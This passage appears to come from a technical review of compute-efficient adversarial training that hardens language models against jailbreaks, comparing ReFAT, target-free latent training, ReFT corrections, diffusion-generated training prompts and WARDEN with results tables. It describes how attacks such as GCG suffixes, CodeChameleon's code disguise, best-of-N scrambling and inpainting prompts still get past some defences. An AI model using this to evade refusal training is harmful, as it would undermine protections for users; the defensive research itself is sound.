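| | CAT | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| | ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 18.8% | 52.4% |

With a quarter more compute than refusal training, ReFAT cut GCG's success rate on Gemma from 54.7% to 11.6%. It was about as good as CAT against GCG and better against PAIR on all three models. The largest improvements were against removing the direction, but ReFAT trains on this attack, so they are little evidence of protection against other attacks.

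The only comparison with LAT uses the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. GCG attacks succeeded against it 9.1% of the time and PAIR attacks 20.7%, so LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG and worse against PAIR. The two models were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better.

Over-refusal was also low, with the ReFAT models answering 88% to 98% of 100 XSTest requests. But CAT-trained Llama 3 answered 97% in the same test, compared with 48% in the *MixAT* tests. Yu and colleagues had added 150 other XSTest requests to the training data, which probably explains much of the difference. Adding borderline requests like these takes hardly any compute, though it may help less with other kinds of requests.

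### Attacks that avoid the refusal direction

ReFAT trains a model only against attacks that work by suppressing r. Any protection against attacks that work without suppressing r is a side effect.

Yu and colleagues found that GCG still broke the ReFAT version of Llama 3 with suffixes that made it reply in Italian or very colloquial English. The harmless requests used to estimate r were mostly plain English instructions, so r may be a poor guide to how the model detects harm in other kinds of language. They suggest using more varied requests, which would take almost no extra compute.

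Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, later retrained three models with ReFAT and tested them against a wider range of attacks. They measured how harmful the replies were using the average StrongREJECT score, given here out of 100. ReFAT worked reasonably well against harmful requests in other languages, cutting the score on Mistral 7B from 34.5 to 10.7. The failures in Italian may therefore be fairly specific to the suffixes that GCG found.

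ReFAT did much worse against CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task. The attack's score fell only from 23.3 to 18.9 on Qwen2.5 7B, from 22.3 to 18.7 on Llama 3 8B and from 25.9 to 22.3 on Mistral 7B. Targeted LAT did no better, so the weakness isn't specific to ReFAT. With either method, a defender could greatly reduce the success rates of the standard attacks and still leave this one nearly as effective as before.

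### Searching for many directions at once

Chen and colleagues blame this on a lack of variety. In targeted LAT and ReFAT, the attack makes the model comply in much the same way each time, while real jailbreaks also lead to role-play, computer code or replies in other languages. Their method trains the model against many different changes to its hidden states, and doesn't specify a harmful reply for any of them. Each round has five steps:

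1. The program creates 64 random vectors of length 1, v₁ to v₆₄.
2. It takes 8 harmful requests and adds each vector, multiplied by a strength λ, to their hidden states at layer 10.
3. It measures how much the hidden states at layer 20 move as a result. Averaging over the 8 requests gives one shift, c₁ to c₆₄, for each vector.
4. It adjusts the vectors for ten gradient steps to make the shifts large and different from one another.
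5. It updates the model 20 times, so that it refuses harmful requests under these vectors and still answers ordinary requests as the original model did.

The objective in step 4 is the nuclear norm of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c₆₄], which is the sum of its singular values. The norm grows when the shifts get longer and when they point in different directions. For 64 shifts of length 1, it is 8 if they are identical and 64 if they are all at right angles to one another. Because step 3 averages over requests, a vector that moves different requests in different directions produces only a small average shift.

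This objective has no term for harm, but the model starts out refusing these requests, so a large shift tends to make it stop refusing. In one search, the share of harmful replies was 17% with the random vectors and 72% after two steps. It then stayed between 62% and 72%, while the variety of the harmful replies rose only a little. A search of two or three steps might therefore be nearly as good as one of ten, though a defender would have to check this by training models both ways.

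### Results on three models

The table compares models that Chen and colleagues trained with the new method, targeted LAT and ReFAT. TAP uses a language model to rewrite requests, as PAIR does, but explores several lines of rewriting at once. The average, calculated from the published scores, covers these three attacks and four others. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from OR-Bench that the model refused.

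| Model | Training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Average of seven attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | original | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 5.6% |
| | targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 10.2 | 21.5% |
| | ReFAT | 6.2 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 16.7% |
| | target-free | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | original | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 15.7 | 10.0% |
| | targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 6.6 | 38.4% |
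| | ReFAT | 5.7 | 9.1 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 29.9% |
| | target-free | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | original | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| | targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| | ReFAT | 8.9 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 12.1 | 3.6% |
| | target-free | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 4.2% |

The target-free method has the lowest average on every model, and its average is also lower than that of distributional adversarial training, which widens the range of prompts used in training. Its advantage is greatest against CodeChameleon, as expected from the argument about variety. Over-refusal still roughly doubled on Llama 3 and more than tripled on Mistral. Over-refusal might be worse on another test, because the training data included 1,000 borderline requests from OR-Bench, though none from the part used for testing.

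Chen and colleagues also tried to show that variety causes the improvement. On Qwen2.5, they compared training with no attack, with one targeted direction, with 512 directions, and with the 64 least similar of those 512. The 64 directions protected the model as well as all 512 did, and much better than one. But this doesn't show whether the variety of the directions or their number made the difference, because they didn't also train a model on 64 similar directions.

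### What the parallel search costs

Chen and colleagues count 20 passes per attack for targeted LAT, 1 for ReFAT and 0.31 for their own method. They get 0.31 by counting a pass over all 64 vectors as a single pass. This is the opposite of Sheshadri and colleagues' convention, and it makes the reduction in FLOPs look larger than it is.

Each step runs 64 vectors on 8 requests, or 512 sequences. With ten steps for every 20 updates, that averages 256 forward and backward passes per update, counting each sequence as one pass. The search only needs the layers between 10 and 20, about a third of Llama 3's 32 layers, so a program that skips the rest would do the work of about 80 full passes in each direction. Targeted LAT also needs 80 if it takes ten steps on each of 8 harmful requests per update. By this estimate, the two methods do a similar amount of arithmetic.

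The target-free method does construct attacks faster, however. On one workstation processor, it took 0.012 seconds per attack, compared with 0.24 seconds for ReFAT and 0.85 seconds for targeted LAT. These times exclude the model updates, which take about as long with all three methods.

This speed comes from handling 64 vectors in parallel, which requires about 64 times as much memory for the intermediate results of the search. On a smaller card, the program would have to process the vectors in several batches and would lose some of the speed. Tuning λ also takes extra compute, because a setting that works on one model may be far off on another. The best value on Qwen2.5 was 15, while Chen and colleagues used 1.5 on Llama 3 and Mistral.

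The target-free method saves work in preparing the data because it needs refusals but no harmful replies. ReFAT has the same advantage and fits more easily on a GPU with little memory. The target-free method appears to protect better if the defender has enough memory for its parallel search, but the evidence is one paper that gives no error ranges for its main results.

### The limits of adding a vector

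Chen and colleagues point out that all these methods, including their own, explore only straight-line directions close to the model's existing hidden states. Their program adds the same vector at every token, whatever the request. Rewriting a request as a story or a programming task changes the number of tokens and how they affect each other, and adding a fixed vector can't reproduce all of that. They suspect that the hidden states of real jailbreaks form a complicated curved region, which 64 directions can approximate only locally.

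The results against TAP are consistent with this. TAP rewrites the whole request, and on Qwen2.5 and Mistral it remained the most effective of the seven attacks after target-free training, with scores above 11. Chen and colleagues suggest that future attacks on hidden states should vary with the request or combine directions in non-linear ways. Either change could make the search require more compute again.

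## Updating fewer parameters and attacking a smaller copy

A defender can also train fewer parameters or compress the ones that stay fixed. This mainly saves memory, because the attack search still has to run the full model many times. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to save both memory and computation by training a very small correction to the model and running the attack search on a trimmed copy of it.

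### Adapters, compressed weights and edited hidden states

LoRA keeps each weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains an addition to it, so that the layer uses

W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d_out × d_in matrix, B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in. The rank r is small, so A and B together hold far fewer numbers than W₀. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personalising models that run on phones, gives the example of a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B. The adapter has 17.4 million parameters, about 1% of the model's total, and takes up 35 megabytes.

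Quantisation compresses the fixed weights. At 4 bits each instead of 16, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14. The format in *QLoRA* (2023) also stores scaling constants, which add about 0.1 gigabytes for a model of this size. But the processor still multiplies in 16 bits, so the program has to convert each matrix back before every use. A forward pass needs as many multiplications as before, plus the conversions.

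Representation fine-tuning, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, edits the hidden states and leaves all the weights alone. It replaces a hidden state h with

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R and W are trainable matrices with r rows and as many columns as h has entries, and b is a list of r trainable numbers. The rows of R have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they define r directions. Rh is the position of h along those directions. The formula replaces it with a learned position, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, a correction with r = 64 has about 524,000 parameters.

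### Why memory falls more than computation

Training fewer parameters barely changes the compute needed for passes through the model. In a comparison by He and colleagues, CAT with LoRA updates 0.56% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B and uses 184.5 trillion FLOPs per 512-token training example, while LAT updates every parameter and uses 167.0 trillion. CAT uses more mainly because its search takes ten steps, compared to LAT's eight.

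LoRA's memory saving is limited because the backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer that contains an adapter. On Pythia-1.4B, CAT with LoRA peaked at 25.3 gigabytes, almost the same as the 25.4 for LAT with full training. The model's weights take up less than 3 gigabytes at 16 bits, so most of CAT's memory must have gone to intermediate results and other working storage. In the training runs in *MixAT*, CAT similarly needed two to three times the memory that the weights would take up at 16 bits, using 47 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model and 151 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

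ReFT can reduce this working storage as well. If the only trainable parameters are in one middle layer, the update's backward pass can stop there, so the program doesn't have to keep intermediate results from the earlier layers for the update. Stopping early also saves some computation.

### Correcting a window of tokens

He and colleagues worked with classifiers, as Howe and colleagues had. They first trained three language models to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Their method then freezes the classifier and adds a ReFT correction at one layer. For each batch of reviews, the program uses eight PGD steps to search for a harmful change to the hidden states of the last 20 tokens. It then updates the correction so that the classifier gives the right label both with and without the attack.

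The final layer of such a classifier uses only the last token's hidden state, so it might seem enough to correct that token. This fails because of attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. A ten-token suffix disturbs ten positions. If the program corrects only the last one, the next layer mixes the other nine disturbances back into it. What they add to the last token is

Σ αₜ W_V Δₜ

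where Δₜ is the disturbance at position t, αₜ is the weight the last token gives to that position, and W_V is the matrix that prepares hidden states for mixing. He and colleagues prove that the error in the layer's attention output is at least the length of this sum, minus two terms. One covers any error left at the last token, and the other covers changes in the attention weights. When those terms are small, the attack gets through even if the correction restores the last token perfectly.

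A second theorem bounds the error when the correction covers the whole attacked window. It assumes that training has already brought every hidden state in the window close to its original value, so it doesn't show that training will succeed. The experiments are better evidence that the method works. On Pythia-1.4B, extending the correction from one token to 20 lowered GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews. Placing the correction in a late layer was much less effective, probably because the disturbance had already spread through most of the model.

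The window helps less against attacks placed elsewhere. With the correction, attacks placed 90% of the way through the review succeeded 34% of the time, down from 58%. The success rate for attacks at the start fell from 26% to 24%, which could be chance with 100 test reviews.

A correction can also be too small. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded 94% of the time with r = 4, 87% with r = 16, 56% with r = 32 and 15% with r = 64. The rate was still falling steeply at 64, the highest value in the experiment. Doubling r again would add about half a million parameters, which need only a few megabytes, so a defender has little reason not to try a larger value.

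### Searching on a pruned copy

The eight attack steps account for about two-thirds of LAT's compute. To reduce this, He and colleagues run these steps on a surrogate, a copy of the model with some neurons removed, and then apply the resulting attack to the full model. They remove neurons only from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. These blocks contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Removing neurons inside them doesn't change the size of the hidden states, so an attack computed on the copy has the right dimensions for the full model.

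To choose which neurons to keep, the program runs a small set of ordinary training examples and gives each neuron the score

s = Σ |a · ∂L/∂a|

where a is the neuron's activation (its output for one token), L is the loss, and the sum runs over all the tokens and examples. Setting a to zero would change the loss by roughly a · ∂L/∂a, so the score estimates how much the loss depends on the neuron. The program ranks the neurons from all layers together and removes those at the bottom. Most of the neurons it removes are in the later layers.

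The table gives GCG's success rate against Pythia-1.4B after training with different surrogates.

| MLP neurons removed | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26% | 26% |
| 25% | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | 89% | 76% |

Removing a quarter of the neurons weakened the protection only moderately on film reviews. On spam it seems to have helped, and He and colleagues suggest that pruning may remove neurons that add noise to the search. Removing half destroyed most of the protection on both tasks. How the neurons are chosen matters just as much. On film reviews, when 25% of the neurons were removed at random, GCG still succeeded 95% of the time, close to the 97% for a model with no adversarial training. Choosing neurons by how differently they respond to positive and negative reviews gave 97%. A defender with a poor surrogate therefore spends compute on training that adds almost no protection.

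He and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why their score works. It bounds how much weaker an attack step becomes on the surrogate, using the combined activation and gradient of the removed neurons during the attack. The scores only approximate this quantity because the program calculates them beforehand on clean examples. The proof also assumes that no removed neuron has an activation near zero, although a near-zero activation is one reason a neuron can get a low score.

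Pruning saves about 20% of the FLOPs per training step, according to He and colleagues, though the formula in their appendix gives closer to 15%. Larger savings would require more aggressive pruning, and the results at 50% pruning leave little room for that.

### Cost and robustness on film reviews

The next table compares three other methods with the complete method, which uses a ReFT correction and a surrogate missing 25% of its MLP neurons. "R2D2" here means Howe and colleagues' version, which uses a growing pool of text attacks. The random attack tries up to 500 random suffixes. The last column gives compute in trillions of FLOPs per 512-token training example.

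| Model | Training | Accuracy | Random attack | GCG | Parameters trained | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 98% | 93% | 97% | none | none |
| | R2D2 | 100% | 8% | 58% | 100% | 3,750.4 |
| | LAT | 95% | 0% | 2% | 100% | 167.0 |
| | CAT with LoRA | 98% | 1% | 8% | 0.56% | 184.5 |
| | ReFT and surrogate | 98% | 5% | 15% | 0.0066% | 139.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | none | 100% | 98% | 99% | none | none |
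| | R2D2 | 96% | 7% | 35% | 100% | 331.2 |
| | LAT | 95% | 6% | 10% | 100% | 66.4 |
| | CAT with LoRA | 97% | 3% | 35% | 0.96% | 75.9 |
| | ReFT and surrogate | 98% | 38% | 26% | 0.0085% | 39.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | none | 97% | 73% | 97% | none | none |
| | R2D2 | 100% | 5% | 19% | 100% | 161.7 |
| | LAT | 96% | 1% | 14% | 100% | 28.6 |
| | CAT with LoRA | 98% | 4% | 19% | 0.95% | 32.2 |
| | ReFT and surrogate | 94% | 14% | 33% | 0.0203% | 19.6 |

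The new method uses an average of 29.6% fewer FLOPs than LAT, but GCG's success rate is 13 to 19 percentage points higher. The reduction in FLOPs is 41% on Qwen and 32% on Pythia but only 16% on Llama, the largest of the three models. Part of the reduction on Qwen comes from attacking a later layer than LAT did, which shortens the search's backward pass. If LAT attacked the same layer, the reduction would be about 34%.

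The 139.8 trillion FLOPs reported for Llama may be a mistake, because the formula in the paper's appendix gives that number for an unpruned surrogate. Removing 25% of the MLP neurons should reduce it to about 118 trillion, which would make the saving 29%. If only the calculation is wrong, the method saves more compute on Llama than the table shows. But if the training run used an unpruned copy, the 15% success rate is not evidence that pruning works on a model of this size.

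A defender could also save compute by keeping LAT but running fewer attack steps. By the same formula, LAT with six steps instead of eight would take about 139 trillion FLOPs on Llama, nearly the same as the new method's published figure. He and colleagues don't test this. LAT has a large lead in robustness at eight steps and might keep most of it at six, so a defender with enough memory but little compute should probably try fewer steps first.

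The success rates probably also understate what a persistent attacker could do. He and colleagues ran GCG for ten rounds of 128 candidates, whereas Howe and colleagues ran it for up to 128 rounds. On Qwen, the random attack succeeded more often than GCG against the new method. An attacker can choose the better of the two, so the real attack success rate on Qwen is at least 38% against the new method, compared with at least 35% against CAT and 10% against LAT.

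### Measured time and memory

He and colleagues measured time and memory on the two smaller models, using an H200, a data-centre processor.

| Model | Training | Seconds per step | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | CAT with LoRA | 0.79 | 25.3 GB |
| | LAT | 0.65 | 25.4 GB |
| | ReFT | 0.44 | 11.0 GB |
| Qwen2.5 3B | CAT with LoRA | 0.86 | 51.2 GB |
| | LAT | 0.65 | 56.4 GB |
| | ReFT | 0.57 | 14.8 GB |

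Peak memory was 56.6% lower than with LAT on Pythia and 73.8% lower on Qwen. Time per step fell by 31.8% on Pythia, in line with the FLOP estimate, but by only 12.7% on Qwen, where the estimate was 41%. He and colleagues attribute the smaller time savings to fixed overhead, such as starting operations on the processor and moving data, which doesn't shrink with the number of FLOPs.

The memory saving is the stronger reason to use this method. Training Qwen2.5 3B with LAT at these settings would not fit on a 40-gigabyte card, while the ReFT version would fit on a 24-gigabyte consumer card. A defender could also reduce LAT's memory use with smaller batches or by recalculating intermediate results, but both would slow training.

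### Spam and passwords

Results on two other tasks, both with Pythia-1.4B, change the ranking of the methods. The table gives the success rate of each attack.

| Training | Spam, random | Spam, GCG | Passwords, random | Passwords, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| R2D2 | 3% | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| LAT | 11% | 29% | 51% | 88% |
| ReFT and surrogate | 2% | 8% | 52% | 52% |

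On spam, the lower-compute method protected the model better than LAT and about as well as training on text attacks. On the password-matching task, LAT barely reduced GCG's success rate, and the lower-compute method did better but still failed about half the time. The inputs for this task are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix makes up a third or more of the text. He and colleagues suggest that training on changed hidden states gives poor protection when the suffix is about as long as the prompt.

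Training on text attacks worked best on passwords by a wide margin, but the comparison may favour it because, by the paper's description, R2D2 took its training examples from the same set of 100 that the researchers used for the final tests. Even so, LAT's failure gives defenders with short inputs reason to be cautious about it. A token search also takes much less compute for a small classifier with short inputs than for a chatbot, so it may be practical there.

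All of these results come from classifiers. He and colleagues expect the compute savings to carry over to models that write text, but leave the robustness of those models to future work. There is some reason for doubt, because a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request changes far more than 20 tokens, and a chatbot's reply consists of new tokens outside the corrected window.

### Adapters and full training in chatbots

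LoRA is already common in adversarial training of chatbots, as in the CAT experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) goes further and trains LoRA parameters in only a few layers, such as layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama 3 8B. It is harder to tell whether updating all the parameters would have made such models more robust, because that requires training the same model with and without LoRA.

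*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also compares LoRA with full training, for its own method of strengthening refusals. On Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, LoRA came within about 0.6 percentage points of full training, both in accuracy and in the average success rate of four attacks. The adapters had a rank of 128 and held about 5% of the models' parameters, several times more than those in He and colleagues' CAT runs. A defender who uses a much smaller adapter may not get the same protection.

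Evidence from ordinary safety training, which doesn't include attacks in the training loop, also favours LoRA. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full training did, and preserved much more of their ability in mathematics, science and programming. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) argues for LoRA after comparing it with full training, using data built from 4,000 jailbreak examples. These results make it less likely that LoRA greatly reduces a chatbot's usefulness, but a model can reliably refuse direct harmful requests and still be easy to jailbreak.

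*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a less favourable result for LoRA in classifiers that detect unsafe prompts. For models that read text from left to right, as chatbots do, scores on a collection of jailbreaks with LoRA were within about two points of those with full training. For an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, the average score was 63.8 with LoRA and 69.6 with full training. LoRA therefore looks like a reasonable default for a chatbot if its rank is high enough, but a defender training a small encoder as a filter may do better to update all of its parameters.

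### Moving an adapter to a new model

If an adapter trained on one version of a model also protected the next version, the defender could skip both the search for attacks and the training update, saving far more compute than any of the methods above.

Adapters sometimes work on a model closely related to the one they were trained on. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained adapters on base models, which have had no chat training, and attached them to the chat versions without further training. Training the adapters directly on the chat versions gave no consistent advantage. On Qwen3.5-4B, their method raised the defence rate against two multi-turn jailbreaks by about 30 percentage points, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points.

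Lowet and Kurzeja made these adapters without adversarial training. They trained one adapter on synthetic text about an AI system following a set of principles, trained another on similar text without the principles, and subtracted the second from the first. They had first tried training on refused requests and successful jailbreaks, but that generalized poorly to new jailbreaks. So the experiment shows that some protection can transfer between versions of a model, but an adapter trained on attacks might behave differently.

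Other work suggests that whether an adapter can be reused depends on how much the model has changed. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached adapters for ordinary tasks to updated versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that only some updates made them work worse, probably because an update can change the hidden states an adapter relies on. *SafeGene* (2026) reuses one safety adapter across models that share an architecture but were fine-tuned differently, and recalculates only how strongly to apply it at each layer.

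A new architecture is a bigger obstacle, because the old matrices may not fit. *Heirloom* describes one upgrade in which the new model has fewer layers, a different kind of attention in three of every four layers, and a different vocabulary. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) converts adapters between models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma without training, by matching the main directions of their weight matrices. *GRAFT* (2026) instead uses an old adapter as the starting point for training on the new model. It also describes an earlier method, Trans-LoRA, in which the old model generates training data for a new adapter. For a robust adapter, that data would probably have to include attacks, since a new model could learn the old one's ordinary answers without learning its resistance to jailbreaks.

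The most direct evidence on reusing adversarial training comes from robotics. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) takes the changes that adversarial training made to one robot-control model and applies them to models for other tasks, with no adversarial training on the new models. These models control robots from images and instructions, so the paper is only a weak guide to chatbots. But a defender whose new model has the same architecture as the old one can test the idea with little compute by attaching the old adapter and running a set of jailbreaks before doing new adversarial training.

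## Choosing training examples that cover more attacks

More efficient searches and smaller updates reduce the compute needed for each training example, but they can't protect a model against kinds of attack missing from the examples. A model that resists an optimised suffix may still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a rarely used language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues attribute such failures to the choice of training prompts in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026).

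### Two sources of error

A developer trains on a fixed list of prompts and can only approximate the worst attack on each. The search for attacks may miss the most damaging change to a listed prompt, which Hu and colleagues call the adversarial optimisation error. The list may also omit prompts that people write, which they call the approximation error.

CAT, LAT and attack pools reduce the compute needed to keep the optimisation error small, but they do little to reduce the approximation error. MixAT's rewritten requests reduce that error only partly.

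### Prompts from a diffusion model

An ordinary language model writes a reply to a given prompt. To extend the list, a defender needs the reverse, which is a set of prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful reply. A diffusion language model can produce them. It starts with gaps in a text and fills them over several passes, in any order, so it can keep the reply fixed and fill in the prompt. Distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses such a model in four steps:

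1. The program takes a harmful reply for each of 100 behaviours from HarmBench's training set.
2. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, generates 1,000 candidate prompts for each reply.
3. The program runs every candidate on the model it is defending, has a judge score the answer, and keeps the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour.
4. It runs CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

With h for the harmful reply, s for a refusal and d for the diffusion model's distribution, training minimises

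E over h from the dataset and x from d(x | h) of [ max over δ of ( log p(h | x + δ) − log p(s | x + δ) ) ] + w·K

K measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary conversations move from the original ones, and w sets the weight of this penalty. The maximum over δ is CAT's usual attack on the embeddings, and only the source of x is new.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the new prompts can stand in for real ones under certain conditions. Let R be the average worst-case loss over real harmful prompts, and R_d the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

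|R − R_d| ≤ 2Mη

where η is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With η = 1 the bound is 2M, which holds for any two averages between −M and M, so the theorem is informative only if the diffusion model imitates real prompts closely. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts. The actual method also departs from the theorem by keeping only the most effective 1.6% of candidates and by removing the cut-offs from CAT's loss. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for DAT than the proof is.

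### How well DAT protects two models

The next table gives attack success rates on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a different collection from the one used in training. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled copies of each request. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one attack worked, and sending the plain request 1,000 times counts as an attack. Circuit breakers are a defence that redirects the hidden states behind harmful replies.

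| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| | CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| | LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| | circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| | MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| | diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
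| | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| | CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54% |
| | MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 39% |
| | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46% |

The Llama results show both errors. CAT stopped best-of-N completely but did little against inpainting. Training on the diffusion prompts without a continuous attack helped against inpainting but did little against best-of-N. DAT, which combines the two, was the only method that worked reasonably well against both, so a defender with better prompts still needs to run the continuous attack during training.

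DAT's lead on Llama comes almost entirely from the inpainting attack, which generates prompts the same way as DAT's own training. Against GCG and PAIR, DAT did about as well as CAT and slightly worse than MixAT. The tests also include no separate translation or past-tense attacks, even though those failures motivated the method. The gain in "any attack" therefore shows that DAT covers the diffusion model's prompts well, but it is weaker evidence that DAT covers prompts written by people.

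DAT reduced Qwen's general ability somewhat. The model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 86.2% to 81.6%, while CAT lowered it only to 85.6%.

The number and quality of the prompts both mattered. On Llama, increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues used the 16 least effective candidates, the rate was 61%, which was higher than with one effective prompt. The main comparison gives 32%, not 22%, for a model that also used the 16 best prompts, which suggests that differences of ten points can come from the training settings or from chance.

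### What the prompts cost

Hu and colleagues trained all their models with the same number of parameter updates, but they don't report the compute used to generate and score 100,000 candidates. Their comparison therefore leaves out the step that may use the most compute.

The table below gives a rough estimate for Llama 3 8B. It assumes that each candidate and reply together take 128 tokens, that the diffusion model fills in a prompt in 32 passes, and that the judge is about the same size as the other models. Training runs through the 1,600 prompts six times, with 20 attack steps and one full update for each. The times assume the same processor speed as the earlier examples.

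| Stage | Equivalent forward passes | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 100,000 candidates | 3.2 million | 18 hours |
| Running and judging them | 0.2 million | 1.1 hours |
| Adversarial training on 1,600 prompts | 0.4 million | 2.3 hours |

Under these assumptions, preparation takes about eight times as much compute as training. Even with eight diffusion passes per candidate, preparation would take more than twice as much. Each prompt that survives the selection uses about 2,100 model runs, which is close to the compute for an attack in R2D2. The program reuses each prompt six times with a new continuous attack, so the average is about 350 runs per training example. DAT still takes far less compute than a full token search, but more than its update count suggests. The training stages also differed on Qwen, where DAT took 40 attack steps and CAT took 20.

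Generating fewer candidates is the obvious way to save compute, but Hu and colleagues varied only how many they kept. A defender who generated 100 candidates and kept 16 would be less selective, and Hu and colleagues' results with ineffective prompts suggest that this could matter.

Defenders could save more time by sharing candidates. The diffusion model generates them without using the defended model, so one organisation could share a set of 100,000 with many others. By the estimate above, each recipient would then need about 3.4 hours instead of 21 or 22. Defenders could save another hour by using prompts that someone else had already selected for a different model.

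There is some evidence that this would work. Inpainting prompts aimed at Llama 3 8B succeeded much more often than GCG suffixes on five other models, including Gemma 3 12B and two versions of Llama with their own defences. But an attack that transfers isn't necessarily a good training example for the new model, and Hu and colleagues didn't train one model on prompts selected for another. A shared collection would also be useful to attackers, so its owners might have to restrict access.

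### Giving hard examples more weight

A defender can also make better use of existing examples by focusing on the ones that still make the model fail. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* proposes WARDEN, which keeps the attack step of CAT, CAPO or MixAT and changes only how the losses in a batch are combined.

These methods normally take a plain average. WARDEN instead considers every way of reweighting the examples that stays within a distance ρ of equal weights, and minimises the loss under the worst one. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a batch with losses L₁ to L_B, this is equivalent to minimising

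λρ + (λ + κ) · log[ (1/B) · (exp(L₁/(λ + κ)) + … + exp(L_B/(λ + κ))) ]

over both the model's parameters and λ, where λ is at least zero. The constant κ keeps the calculation stable. Each example then influences the update in proportion to exp(L/(λ + κ)).

Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. A plain average would give the hardest example, the one with a loss of 3, 25% of the weight. It gets 29% when λ + κ = 10 and 71% when λ + κ = 1. The program can learn λ gradually during training or calculate the best value for each batch.

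The calculation needs only one loss per example, so it should add almost no time to the ten attack steps, although the paper gives no timings. Tuning probably takes more compute, because the researchers chose ρ, κ and the treatment of λ separately for each model and base method, with values of ρ from 0.05 to 0.8.

The table compares retrained versions of CAT and CAPO with and without WARDEN, using the version that calculates λ for each batch. Attack success is averaged over plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

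| Model | Base method | Attack success, base | Attack success, WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, base | Harmless requests answered, WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| | CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| | CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
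| | CAPO | 0% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

The result for CAPO on Mistral is the most convincing, because attack success fell by more than half and the model still answered nearly all the harmless requests. On Zephyr, some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of any kind, since it stopped answering half of the harmless ones. The gains over CAT are smaller and less certain. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against the released CAT model and 6.3% against the researchers' retrained copy. That difference is larger than the one WARDEN made, and the tests used only 40 requests.

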